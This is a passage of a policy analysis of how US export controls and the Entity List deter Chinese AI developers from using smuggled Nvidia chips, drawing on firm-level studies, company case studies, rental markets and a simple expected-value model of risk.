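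The Entity List entry for SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for facial recognition, names Beijing SenseTime, an operating subsidiary, rather than the holding company whose shares trade in Hong Kong. The Affiliates Rule would extend that listing to companies Beijing SenseTime owns, but not to the holding company. BIS can list a parent by name, but that takes another decision by the committee.

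### Other penalties for handling smuggled chips

A company can break US law by using a smuggled chip, even if it never dealt with the smuggler. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to buy, store, use, finance or service an item while knowing that someone violated the rules in connection with it, and the EAR defines knowledge broadly.

BIS has recently used the prohibition to put whole industries on notice. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) traces the change to 2022, when BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in violation of US controls. The list made it hard for anyone who then serviced one of these planes to claim they didn't know about the violation. On May 13, 2025, BIS took the same approach to Huawei's Ascend processors and other advanced Chinese AI chips, which it believes were probably made in violation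 of US rules.

Lichtenbaum, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, reports that BIS officials also regard some software updates for computers with these chips as prohibited servicing, but he finds the legal basis for this broad reading unclear. Under BIS's guidance, a Chinese developer that replaces smuggled Nvidia chips with Huawei's may still be violating US export controls, so fear of General Prohibition 10 alone would give it little reason to switch.

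A violation can lead to fines, prosecution or a denial order, which bars a company from receiving American exports. The Entity List is separate from these penalties, and so are the Pentagon and Treasury lists.

| Measure | What the government has to establish | Main effect on a Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe there is a significant risk | Suppliers need a license, which BIS usually refuses |
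| Civil fine | A violation, in many cases without proof of intent | A debt that is hard to collect from a company with nothing in the United States |
| Prosecution | A willful violation, beyond reasonable doubt | Fines, and prison for managers whom US authorities can arrest |
| Denial order | A conviction or violation, or an imminent violation for a temporary order | Nobody may supply the company with items subject to the EAR |
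| Pentagon's Section 1260H list | That it is a "Chinese military company" | US defense contractors face limits on dealing with it; exports are unaffected |
| Treasury sanctions list | Conduct covered by a sanctions program | Frozen US assets and no dollar transactions |

The maximum civil fine for each violation is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For one B200 rack at the 2025 black market price of $489,000, that would be about $980,000. Alibaba or ByteDance could pay many such fines without much trouble, so the other consequences of a violation probably concern them more.

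A denial order is more dangerous to a company than a place on the Entity List. BIS imposed one on the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE in April 2018, and within a month ZTE announced that its main operations had ceased. BIS lifted the order that July, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. The Entity List has no comparable procedure for a company to pay for its removal.

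The 1260H list regulates American military contracts, though news reports often present it as another blacklist. The Pentagon added Tencent to it in January 2025, and Washington later cleared Tencent to buy H200s. Being on the Entity List would have made that clearance very unlikely.

### How much listed companies have lost

Albertson and colleagues made the broadest attempt to measure the damage from listing. They looked up 1,227 Chinese organizations on the Entity List in Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts, and found 149 with enough data to study. They compared these firms with similar ones that BIS had not listed, or had not yet listed, between 2012 and 2024.

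The method, called difference-in-differences, estimates how a listed company would have done without the listing. If its revenue goes from 100 to 90 while revenue at comparable companies goes from 100 to 150, the estimated effect is a loss of 40 percent, because 90 is 40 percent below 150. The estimated loss can be large even when the listed company's revenue rises, if revenue at comparable companies rises much faster.

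Albertson and colleagues found that listing reduced a company's revenue by an average of 58 percent, its employment by 33 percent and its total assets by 36 percent. The revenue loss grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent after five years, although the five-year figure comes only from firms listed before 2020. They found no significant effect on solvency and concluded that listed firms shrink but generally survive.

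These numbers are surprisingly large for a measure that restricts only what a company buys. The study suggests that the companies may have made worse products, been unable to fill orders, or seemed risky to customers. The 58 percent figure may also be too high, because the estimates use logarithms. If it is simply a coefficient of 0.58 read as a percentage, the actual fall would be 44 percent.

The sample is a poor match for today's AI developers. It includes listed firms only if they have at least three years of accounts after their listing, which excludes Zhipu, any other firm listed since 2022, and firms that collapsed or stopped reporting. Before its listing, the average listed firm had revenue of about 700 million yuan and about 640 employees, which is close to Zhipu's size in 2025 but much smaller than Alibaba.

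The effects on innovation appear milder and less consistent. *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that listed firms filed 9.9 percent fewer patents than they otherwise would have, or 14 percent fewer after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, and it was smaller among the most inventive firms. A strong developer whose researchers mostly work with other Chinese researchers might therefore lose little.

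Other studies find the opposite. *Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that listing stimulated innovation. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found that affected companies on China's mainland stock exchanges applied for more patents and spent more on research between 2017 and 2022. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that research intensity rose 16.58 percent in the year after a listing, partly because of government subsidies.

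The increase in research intensity is compatible with serious harm. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue, so it rises when revenue falls. A company that kept its research budget unchanged while its revenue fell by 14 percent would show about the same increase. More patents may also mean a company is spending heavily to replace things it used to buy.

### Huawei, SenseTime and Inspur

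The accounts of four listed companies show how much the outcome varies.

| Company | When BIS listed it | Revenue before, billion yuan | Revenue afterwards, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | May 2019 | 721 (2018) | 891 (2020), 637 (2021), 862 (2024) |
| SenseTime | October 2019, one subsidiary | 1.9 (2018) | 4.7 (2021), 3.8 (2022), 3.8 (2024) |
| Inspur Electronic Information | March 2025; parent in March 2023 | 69.5 (2022), 114.8 (2024) | 80.2 (first half of 2025) |
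| Zhipu | January 2025 | 0.31 (2024) | 0.72 (2025), 0.95 (first half of 2026) |

Huawei suffered the clearest damage, but most of it came well after the listing. BIS listed the company and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States in 2019, and its phones lost Google's services. Revenue still grew that year and the next. In 2020 BIS tightened the foreign direct product rule for Huawei, which cut it off from the chips TSMC made to its designs. Revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021. Huawei's sale of its Honor phone brand caused part of the fall, but the timing suggests that losing access to foreign chip factories hurt far more than the original listing.

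Huawei then recovered most of its revenue by developing its own operating system and buying chips from Chinese factories. The recovery took several years and left the company with a worse supply of chips. It shows that a very large company can survive the harshest form of listing, but few AI developers could do the same, because Huawei had tens of thousands of engineers and strong state support.

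The listing's effect on SenseTime is harder to judge. The company's revenue more than doubled between 2018 and 2021, fell by about a fifth in 2022 and was no higher in 2024. Chinese cities were cutting their spending on surveillance systems at the time, which probably explains much of the fall. The listing covered only one subsidiary, and the group was still able to sell shares in Hong Kong in December 2021, even though the US Treasury had just barred Americans from investing in it.

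Inspur Electronic Information, the group's main server company, grew fastest in 2024, when BIS had listed its parent but not the company itself. That growth is better evidence of the limits of listing only a parent than of how much a listing harms a company. BIS listed the company in March 2025, yet its sales in the first half of that year were about 90 percent higher than a year earlier. The company may have been selling machines built from parts it already had, so a few months of sales are not enough to judge the listing's effect.

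### Zhipu, the hard case

Zhipu's case is the closest to a direct test of how a listing affects an AI developer. BIS added the company and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernization through AI research, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

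The business of Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, then grew faster than before. Revenue rose 132 percent in 2025, according to Mo and Chen's *Zhipu accelerates pivot to domestic chips amid AI boom in China*. In the first half of 2026 it rose almost fivefold from a year earlier, to 954 million yuan ($142 million), according to The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half*. Most of this came from selling access to its models online. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) reported that by August its sales had reached an annual rate of $1.6 billion. The company still lost 2.07 billion yuan in the first half, 12 percent less than a year earlier.

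Zhipu's models also improved. It released GLM-4.5 six months after the listing, and a consultancy working for the company ranked the model third in the world on a set of twelve tests. Zhipu, which trades in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas, claims its later models consistently ranked first among open-source models worldwide. Companies choose flattering rankings, but *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground* (Hsiao, 2026) also described Zhipu as closing in on the leading American developers in cybersecurity models.

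All this is hard to reconcile with the idea that a listing cripples a developer. Zhipu's explanation is that it had little to lose. It told prospective investors in late 2025 that the listing had done it no material harm, and that it had not relied on any item subject to the EAR between 2022 and mid-2025. The second claim is surprising, because Zhipu spent 2.2 billion yuan on research in 2024, when nearly all leading models depended on American chips. But Zhipu gets much of its computing power from outside providers, and may not have counted what it rented.

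It is still reasonable to argue that the listing hurt Zhipu, which might have grown even faster without it. If the listing reduced its revenue by 58 percent, the average that Albertson and colleagues found, Zhipu would otherwise have earned about 2.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, which is possible in such a fast-growing market. The same study found that losses build up over five years, and Zhipu has been on the list for less than two. Revenue is also a poor measure of how many chips the company has for training its next model.

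Computing power appears to be a constraint for Zhipu. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said in March 2026 that the company was speeding up its use of Chinese chips because demand for computing had risen sharply since February. He did not blame the Entity List, and Chinese developers that are not on it were short of chips too. Zhipu could also afford alternatives, having raised about $555 million in its first share sale and seven times as much in the later placing.

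The November 2026 limits on offshore rental may do more damage. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, was due in November but might not appear until 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. If the report is right, Zhipu still depended on computing power outside China 22 months after BIS listed it. The listing had not cut off that supply, but the new limits threaten it for both Zhipu and Moonshot.

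## What a large developer gains and risks

A company that can lawfully rent good chips, as Zhipu could even after BIS listed it, has little reason to buy smuggled ones, whether or not it fears the Entity List. The threat of listing matters most to a company that would gain a lot from smuggled chips but also lose a lot from being listed.

### Weighing the gain against the loss

A company's gain from smuggled chips, G, is how much more they are worth to it than its next best source of computing power, minus the dealers' markup and the cost of running the machines without Nvidia's service. Its expected loss is the chance that US officials find out (d), times the chance that they then list the company (q), times the cost of being listed (C). A company that cares only about money should refuse the chips when the expected loss is greater than G, which happens when q is greater than G ÷ (d × C).

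The numbers in this example are illustrative. Some start from reported prices, but nobody has measured the chance of exposure or the cost of a listing. Suppose that in late 2025 a company wants 20,000 B200 chips (2,500 servers) for three years, and can either buy smuggled ones or rent the same number abroad. Dealers in China had charged up to $489,000 per server that summer. If that was 50 percent above the American price, the American price was about $326,000. For the rent, the example uses the B300's index price of $4.55 an hour in November 2025, reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). The B300 is a somewhat better chip than the B200, so using its price makes smuggling look slightly more attractive than it was.

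| Item, over three years | $ million |
|---|---|
| Cost of renting 20,000 chips at $4.55 an hour | 2,391 |
| Less the ordinary price of buying them | −815 |
| Less power, building and staff, at an assumed $1 per chip per hour | −526 |
| Value of owning the chips over renting them | 1,050 |
| Less the black-market premium | −408 |
| Less a tenth of running time, assumed lost for lack of service | −239 |
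| Gain from smuggled chips (G) | 403 |

If the chance of exposure is 20 percent and being listed would cost $10 billion, the expected cost would be $2 billion if exposure always led to a listing. $403 million is about 20 percent of that, so the company should refuse the chips if it thinks exposure would lead to a listing more than about one time in five.

The $10 billion is a guess for a big group. For comparison, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to the Reuters report *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). A company on the Entity List could still spend such a budget on worse chips, so it would lose less than the full amount, but it would also lose other American suppliers.

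Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a long way:

| Change to the example | Gain, $ million | Refuse if the chance of listing after exposure is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 403 | 20% |
| Chance of exposure 5 percent | 403 | 81% |
| Cost of listing $1 billion | 403 | Never: it buys even if listing is certain |
| Cost of listing $50 billion | 403 | 4% |
| A quarter of running time lost for lack of service | 44 | 2% |
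| Rent of $7.19 an hour | 1,652 | 83% |
| Black-market price of $3.4 million per server | −6,874 | Always: it refuses even if listing is impossible |

If a company loses a quarter of its diverted machines' running time because it can't get them serviced, it gains almost nothing by buying them, and even a very small risk of being put on the Entity List is enough to deter it. Nvidia's argument that diverted machines are a bad buy could therefore explain a company's refusal about as well as the Entity List does.

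Both prices at the bottom of the table come from November 2026. Stan reports that a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour late that month, and that a B300 server cost as much as $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market. At eight chips per server, that is $425,000 per chip, or almost seven years of continuous rent. At that rent, and with the other assumptions unchanged, a smuggled server is worth buying only below about $1.15 million. A company that could still rent abroad therefore had a purely commercial reason to refuse smuggled chips.

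A developer that pays $3.4 million for a server presumably cannot rent abroad or needs the chips inside China, though this may be an asking price that few people pay. Such a developer would have to compare smuggled chips with Chinese ones. At that price, 2,500 servers would cost $8.5 billion, nearly twice Tencent's planned Nvidia budget for 2027. Few Chinese companies could spend that much, and an order this large would probably raise the price further.

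The formula leaves out the chance that BIS lists the company even if it avoids smuggled chips. BIS can list a company that has broken no export rule, so only the added risk from using smuggled chips should deter a company. If the company in the example already faced a 10 percent chance of being listed, it should refuse the chips only if exposure would raise that chance above 30 percent. A developer that expects to be listed whatever it does has little to gain from avoiding smuggled chips.

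The formula also treats a 4 percent chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $400 million. A board may well be more cautious, since a listing is hard to reverse and no insurer covers it. The company would then refuse smuggled chips at a lower chance of being listed.

### Detecting a ring and exposing its customer

The assumed 20 percent chance of exposure is close to Epoch AI's guess that the public has learned of about a quarter of all diversion, but the two numbers measure different things. Epoch AI's rate estimates the share of chips leaving the lawful supply chain that later turned up in an indictment or a news story, including chips whose final user nobody has publicly identified, as in the Super Micro case.

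The public record identifies the final users of about 2,500 smuggled chips, or about half a percent of the roughly 466,000 in Epoch AI's median estimate. The share of chips publicly known to have been diverted is more than forty times as large, at 25 percent. A developer that took that 25 percent as its own risk of being identified would greatly overestimate the danger, at least if it were an average buyer.

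A large developer can face a higher risk of exposure than an average buyer because it may need several smuggling rings to fill its order. Suppose that investigators have a 25 percent chance of catching any one ring, and that one in five of the rings they catch leads them to the customer. A company that buys from one ring then has a 5 percent chance of exposure. If it needs four rings to supply 20,000 chips, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. Buying everything from one ring would lower the risk to 5 percent under these assumptions, but that ring would have to move 2,500 servers, and investigators would be more likely to notice it.

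Famous developers also attract attention unrelated to smugglers. A former employee can talk, and US intelligence agencies have more reason to watch a leading lab than an appliance maker. The committee that decides on listings needs only reasonable cause and can use nonpublic information. The half-percent rate is therefore probably much too low for a company like Alibaba.

A company that is exposed may still not be listed. In July 2026, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to an export control list since October, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. A company that expected this to continue might act as if it had almost no chance of being listed.

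### Renting abroad

In early 2026, a large group that wanted 20,000 B200s could get access to them overseas without a smuggler. ByteDance's $2.5 billion deal in Malaysia was for about 36,000. That is close to $70,000 per chip, compared with about $61,000 on China's black market in the summer of 2025, but the Malaysian price presumably also covers networking and other equipment that a single server lacks. Alibaba was also training models in Southeast Asia. Much smaller companies could rent chips too. INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up, had access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

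The British company Nscale had about $3 billion of compute leases with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Tencent was to use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia. Chinese firms dominate Southeast Asia's rental market, according to Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026).

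Nvidia defended the practice in a statement quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*, saying that the export rules deliberately let companies run clouds in countries outside the controls and that its own staff vetted every cloud partner before delivery. A group that rented from such a partner got working machines, Nvidia's support and a defensible legal position.

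The example leaves out some drawbacks of renting. An article in Tom's Hardware about Nvidia's newer Rubin chips lists limited allocations, delays from sending data across borders, little freedom to customize the systems and sometimes queues. A developer that wants to change its networking or cooling to suit one large training run would rather own the machines. It may also have data that it cannot send abroad. Because of these drawbacks, the rental price understates the value of smuggled chips, though the leading developers evidently put up with them when they rent.

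Washington had begun to close this route before the November rule. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* cites a Bloomberg report that BIS's enforcement staff were drawing up two lists of countries. The first was of countries with black markets that move chips into China, and the second was of countries hosting chips that Chinese firms used remotely, which was legal at the time.

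In early December 2026, the existing rentals are in a grace period that ends in mid-February. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, puts the license threshold at about 330 B200s, low enough to cover nearly all of the rentals. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are about seven times the threshold and ByteDance's 36,000 are about 109 times, so the operators of both will need licenses if those rentals are still running. Malaysia has told 117 approved data center projects to comply, according to Stan.

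The rental market reacted within days. The chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that compiles the price index, told Bloomberg that data centers selling to Tencent and other Chinese companies had spare capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". The price of a B300 fell by 7 percent in a month but was still well above its level a year earlier. Chips meant for Chinese users are thus becoming available to other customers, while alternatives remain scarce in China.

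### Stockpiled H20s and licensed H200s

The large groups can also use the H20s they bought before April 2025. An H20 does about 15 percent as much arithmetic as an H100, so matching 20,000 B200s would take around 330,000 H20s. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had aimed to buy a million in total, or about 330,000 each if shared equally. But a training job spread over 330,000 weak chips loses far more time to communication between chips than one on 20,000 strong ones. The H20s remain lawful and useful for running finished models. As of December 2026, they are aging, and China's own import restrictions make it hard to buy more.

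The H200 looks much better on paper. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, including some for Alibaba and Tencent. That is nearly twice as many chips as Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025, and more than the earlier reported clearances, which would come to about 750,000 H200s. The committee alleges that some intermediaries in Nvidia's applications may be fronts for smuggling, so even a licensed purchase may involve a dubious supplier.

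China at first refused to let the companies take delivery. It relented a little in July 2026, when officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), each company had to apply and explain how many chips it needed and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. 권 (2026), in *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*, also reports that companies must use the H200s only for training and run their finished models on Chinese chips.

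The first deliveries were small. *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in August that the two companies had received 10,000 H200s each. That many H200s have about the same computing capacity as 4,000 B200s, a fifth of what the company in the example wants. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

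That condition makes the allowance much less useful. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* says that most of the licensed chips must stay in Hong Kong, which cannot power them. A hundred thousand H200s would draw about 125 megawatts before cooling, if their servers use as much electricity as H100 servers do. The 20,000 chips known to have been delivered are about 2 percent of the number BIS had approved by November. More may have arrived since August, but as of December 2026 the H200 is still a modest supplement for the companies that Beijing favors.

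### Chinese chips

The large groups are turning to Chinese chips as their rentals come under threat and few H200s arrive. AsiaOne reports that Tencent is considering spending up to half of its 2027 budget for Nvidia chips and rentals with domestic suppliers instead, and most of it if it loses access to Nvidia altogether. Huawei is Tencent's largest Chinese supplier, and Tencent may also buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head, its chip unit. ByteDance is increasing spending on its own designs while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer.

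It is unclear whether large developers can get the chips they want. Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers. TSMC has generally steered these designers toward 28- and 40-nanometer processes, which are much too old for a competitive AI chip. Three of AsiaOne's sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow. Tencent's president said the new US rule "sets everyone back in China," and Alibaba's chief executive said in November that the group might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data center capacity.

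These plans are weak evidence that the large groups do not expect smugglers to fill the gap. A company that could quietly buy tens of thousands of Blackwells at a reasonable price would have less reason to cut its data center plans. But nobody would tell a reporter about a plan to buy smuggled chips. The three companies also have not decided how much to move, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

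### Beijing's own reasons against Nvidia chips

A Chinese group might also avoid smuggled chips because its own government restricts foreign ones. China has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, as 3DTested reports, and it has limited imports of both the H20 and the H200. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who think Beijing let in some H200s to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and remains focused on technological self-sufficiency.

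Chinese law generally allows a company to buy smuggled chips, but a group that applies for H200s has to tell Chinese officials how many chips it needs and what for. Having many unapproved Blackwells would be awkward to explain to those officials, who also decide on many other things the group wants. The group could refuse every smuggled chip for that reason, without considering BIS at all, so its refusal alone does not show that the Entity List deters it.

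Pressure from Beijing and fear of the Entity List should affect companies' behavior differently. Pressure from Beijing discourages the use of any Nvidia chip inside China, including lawful ones, but should be much weaker for chips that a company rents abroad. Fear of the Entity List discourages the use of smuggled chips but not lawful purchases. In 2026 the groups were renting Blackwells abroad and applying for H200s, which fits either motive because BIS and Beijing both allowed those transactions up to a point.

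Evidence from before the middle of 2025 is more useful, because Chinese companies were then buying H20s by the hundred thousand and Beijing was evidently doing little to stop them. If the dealers who spoke to the *Financial Times* in July 2025 were right, American law was keeping companies with global operations from ordering B200s while pressure from Beijing was weak. Fear of a fine or of losing Nvidia's support could still have been part of the reason, and the dealers did not single out the Entity List.

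### A group with foreign business and its own chip designs

Alibaba has more reasons to refuse smuggled chips than other kinds of buyers do. It sells cloud services abroad, rents foreign data centers, has a US license for H200s and designs chips that need advanced factories. A listing would threaten all of these, and a listing with the footnote BIS created for Huawei could end its remaining foreign chip production. ByteDance and Tencent are in a similar position. In the example, the company should refuse once the chance of a listing reaches 20 percent if the listing would cost it $10 billion, or 4 percent if it would cost $50 billion.

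But the new US rules apply to every Chinese company, and they already block some of what a listing would block. If Alibaba can no longer rent Blackwells or get advanced chips from TSMC, a listing costs it less. If the cost in the example falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, the company should refuse only if the chance of listing after exposure is above 40 percent. When Washington restricts all companies at once, it can weaken its threat against each one, unless it grants licenses to those that behave well.

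Losing the rentals makes smuggled chips more valuable to Alibaba. The large groups are therefore likely to be more tempted to buy them in 2027 than they were in 2025, although prices in Shenzhen and the remaining H200 licenses are still reasons not to.

### A specialist lab

Moonshot and DeepSeek have smaller foreign businesses and fewer American suppliers than Alibaba. If a listing would cost such a lab only $1 billion, buying the chips in the example would make financial sense even if exposure always led to a listing. A small lab could hardly afford 20,000 chips, but the same reasoning applies to an order of 2,000. The smaller order would bring a smaller gain, but it would also involve fewer middlemen who could expose the buyer.

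How much a listing harms a lab depends on where the lab gets its computing power. Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, according to Cornelißen, citing The Information. Losing that access entirely could double the time between Moonshot's major releases, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report. A listing could have the same effect, even though it does not by itself ban renting chips. In November 2026, Malaysia advised data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on US blacklists, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

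Until November, Moonshot had a good reason to stay off the Entity List. If it cannot get licensed rentals after February, much of that reason will disappear when it most needs chips. DeepSeek's parent has long owned data centers in China, so DeepSeek had less to lose if foreign operators turned it away. It does have some lawful supply to protect, since Beijing included it among the companies that could apply for H200s. Its parent's data centers also give it somewhere to install smuggled chips, whereas a lab that only rents would first have to find a site.

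### A company already on the list

Zhipu is already on the Entity List, so BIS cannot deter it by threatening to list it. BIS could still apply a harsher footnote or a denial order, and the Treasury could impose sanctions. But Zhipu has already suffered most of the harm that a listing causes, so by the logic of the example it should be more willing than Alibaba to use smuggled chips.

Listed companies are known to have rented chips. iFlytek, a voice-recognition company that BIS listed in 2019, rented Nvidia A100s, according to ForkLog's *Media*, which relays an older *Financial Times* report. "iFlytek cannot buy chips, but that's not a problem," employees said, although they found renting expensive. This suggests that a good lawful alternative can keep a company away from smugglers even when the Entity List no longer threatens it. iFlytek may have bought some smuggled chips as well, but the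 report gives no evidence of that.

Zhipu will be a test of what happens when a large developer can no longer rely on rented computing power. According to The Business Times, its GLM-5.5 model was already late, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The limits on rented computing power could delay it further. Zhipu has little to fear from BIS, so if it could easily replace its rented chips with smuggled ones, the limits should not delay it much. If they do, the likeliest explanation is that the black market cannot supply enough matching chips quickly at a price Zhipu can pay. That shortage would limit every large developer, whether or not the Entity List deters it.

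### A university

A university that wants two H200s needs no warehouse, no cluster and little support from Nvidia. It usually has no American license to protect, and renting two chips abroad may not be worth the trouble. Northwestern Polytechnical has been on the Entity List since 2001, so C is close to zero for its purchase.

Universities also publish their tenders, which makes exposure almost certain, yet they keep buying. An unlisted university such as Shenzhen University, which bought three H100s, must think that a listing is very unlikely or would do it very little harm. A university with large American research partnerships might see it differently. But Alibaba would lose far more from a listing than any of these universities, so their purchases are weak evidence of what Alibaba would risk.

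## How often Washington has used the threat

When Shenzhen University bought its three H100s in September 2026, BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List for eleven months. Whoever approved the purchase had good reason to think a listing was unlikely. A large developer considering a much bigger order could have drawn the same conclusion from that record, at least until November.

### Frequent listings, then none

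The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average between 2018 and 2024, according to Koren and Spicher's CSIS analysis, *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). Additions remained frequent in 2025. BIS listed Zhipu in January and 80 organizations, including six Inspur subsidiaries, in March. Its *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added 32 more in September, and another round followed in early October.

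When BIS listed AI companies, it usually cited their work for the Chinese state. It listed SenseTime and iFlytek in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, and later Zhipu over military research. It is not known to have listed any large developer in those years for using smuggled chips. So even when listings were frequent, they gave ByteDance little indication of what would happen if officials found smuggled Blackwells in one of its data centers. They showed only that BIS would list a prominent Chinese AI company without much warning.

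At the end of October 2025, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and eased their trade war. According to Koren and Spicher, Commerce then paused export control actions affecting China and suspended the Affiliates Rule. The next known additions to the Entity List came on November 23, 2026, more than 400 days after the previous ones. At the earlier pace, BIS would have updated the list about eleven times. When the gap had lasted eight months, Koren and Spicher already described it as the longest since 2008.

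The US kept enforcing restrictions on companies already on the list during the pause. Koren and Spicher count seven US export enforcement actions in 2026 up to late June, and all but one concerned violations of Entity List restrictions. An American supplier could still be penalized for selling to a company that BIS had listed years before. The consequences of being listed therefore stayed about the same, while the chance of being added fell sharply.

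A list that nobody updates also becomes easier to evade. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco Technology Company, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. Tenco kept changing its name, and BIS had to amend the entry in 2022 and 2024. A chip broker can change its name in a few days, but Alibaba can't, so the pause probably helped middlemen more than large groups.

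### DeepSeek and the companies in the queue

Officials still had companies to list during the pause. In June 2026, Reuters reported in *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* that the interagency committee had approved DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and others for listing in 2025, but Commerce had never published the decisions. More than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks had still not been listed. According to one source, at least 75 Chinese entities that make advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models had gone through the committee.

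US officials had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and of using shell companies to seek restricted chips. Some lesser-known companies are better evidence about smuggling. A source told Reuters that officials had identified dozens of Chinese companies in 2025 for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, and that BIS had listed none of them. These obscure dealers do exactly what the chip controls forbid, and their tenders are often public. If Washington would not list them, a developer could reasonably doubt that it would list a national champion.

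Two of the sources said BIS had stopped adding to the Entity List because the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. China dominates the supply of rare earth minerals that American defense, car and chip companies need, and it had shown that it would use this as leverage. Sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese parties. Reuters does not describe an order from the White House, so it is unclear how far Kessler was following instructions. BIS did not directly answer when asked why it had stopped. It said it used many tools, including the Entity List, "on a daily basis", but it had not added to the list since October.

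*US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted an expert who called the report, if true, "a positive signal" for US-China relations. A foreign ministry spokesman responded by repeating China's opposition to the Entity List itself.

The committee was satisfied with the evidence against these companies, but they still faced no penalty, and that is the important fact for deterrence. The chance of a listing depended more on the trade talks than on anything a company had done. For the example company that wants 20,000 B200s, the chips stop being worth the risk once the chance of a listing after exposure reaches about 20 percent. In the spring of 2026, a board could reasonably have estimated that chance at less than 20 percent.

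But a board would also have to consider how long the truce would last. A server bought in 2026 may run until 2029 or later, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can list a company for something it did years earlier. Its October rule restated the standard, which covers organizations that "have been involved" in harmful activities as well as those that still are (BIS, 2025). The committee has also finished its work on many of the waiting names, so BIS could publish them within days if relations worsened. A company that bought smuggled chips during the pause was relying on several years of tolerable relations between Washington and Beijing, which was not safe to assume.

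If the committee had already voted to list DeepSeek, avoiding smuggled chips from then on would help the company only if officials were willing to reconsider. The truce was protecting DeepSeek, but the company could do little to prolong it. DeepSeek may not have known about the vote until June 2026. After that, the threat of listing gave it less reason to behave well than it gave companies with no vote against them.

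### Megaspeed and the chips nobody could find

BIS ended the pause by acting against Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the center of the biggest diversion case after Super Micro's. Megaspeed grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business with ties to the state, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Megaspeed called itself a "premier business partner of Nvidia" and quickly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Grunewald writes that it bought servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

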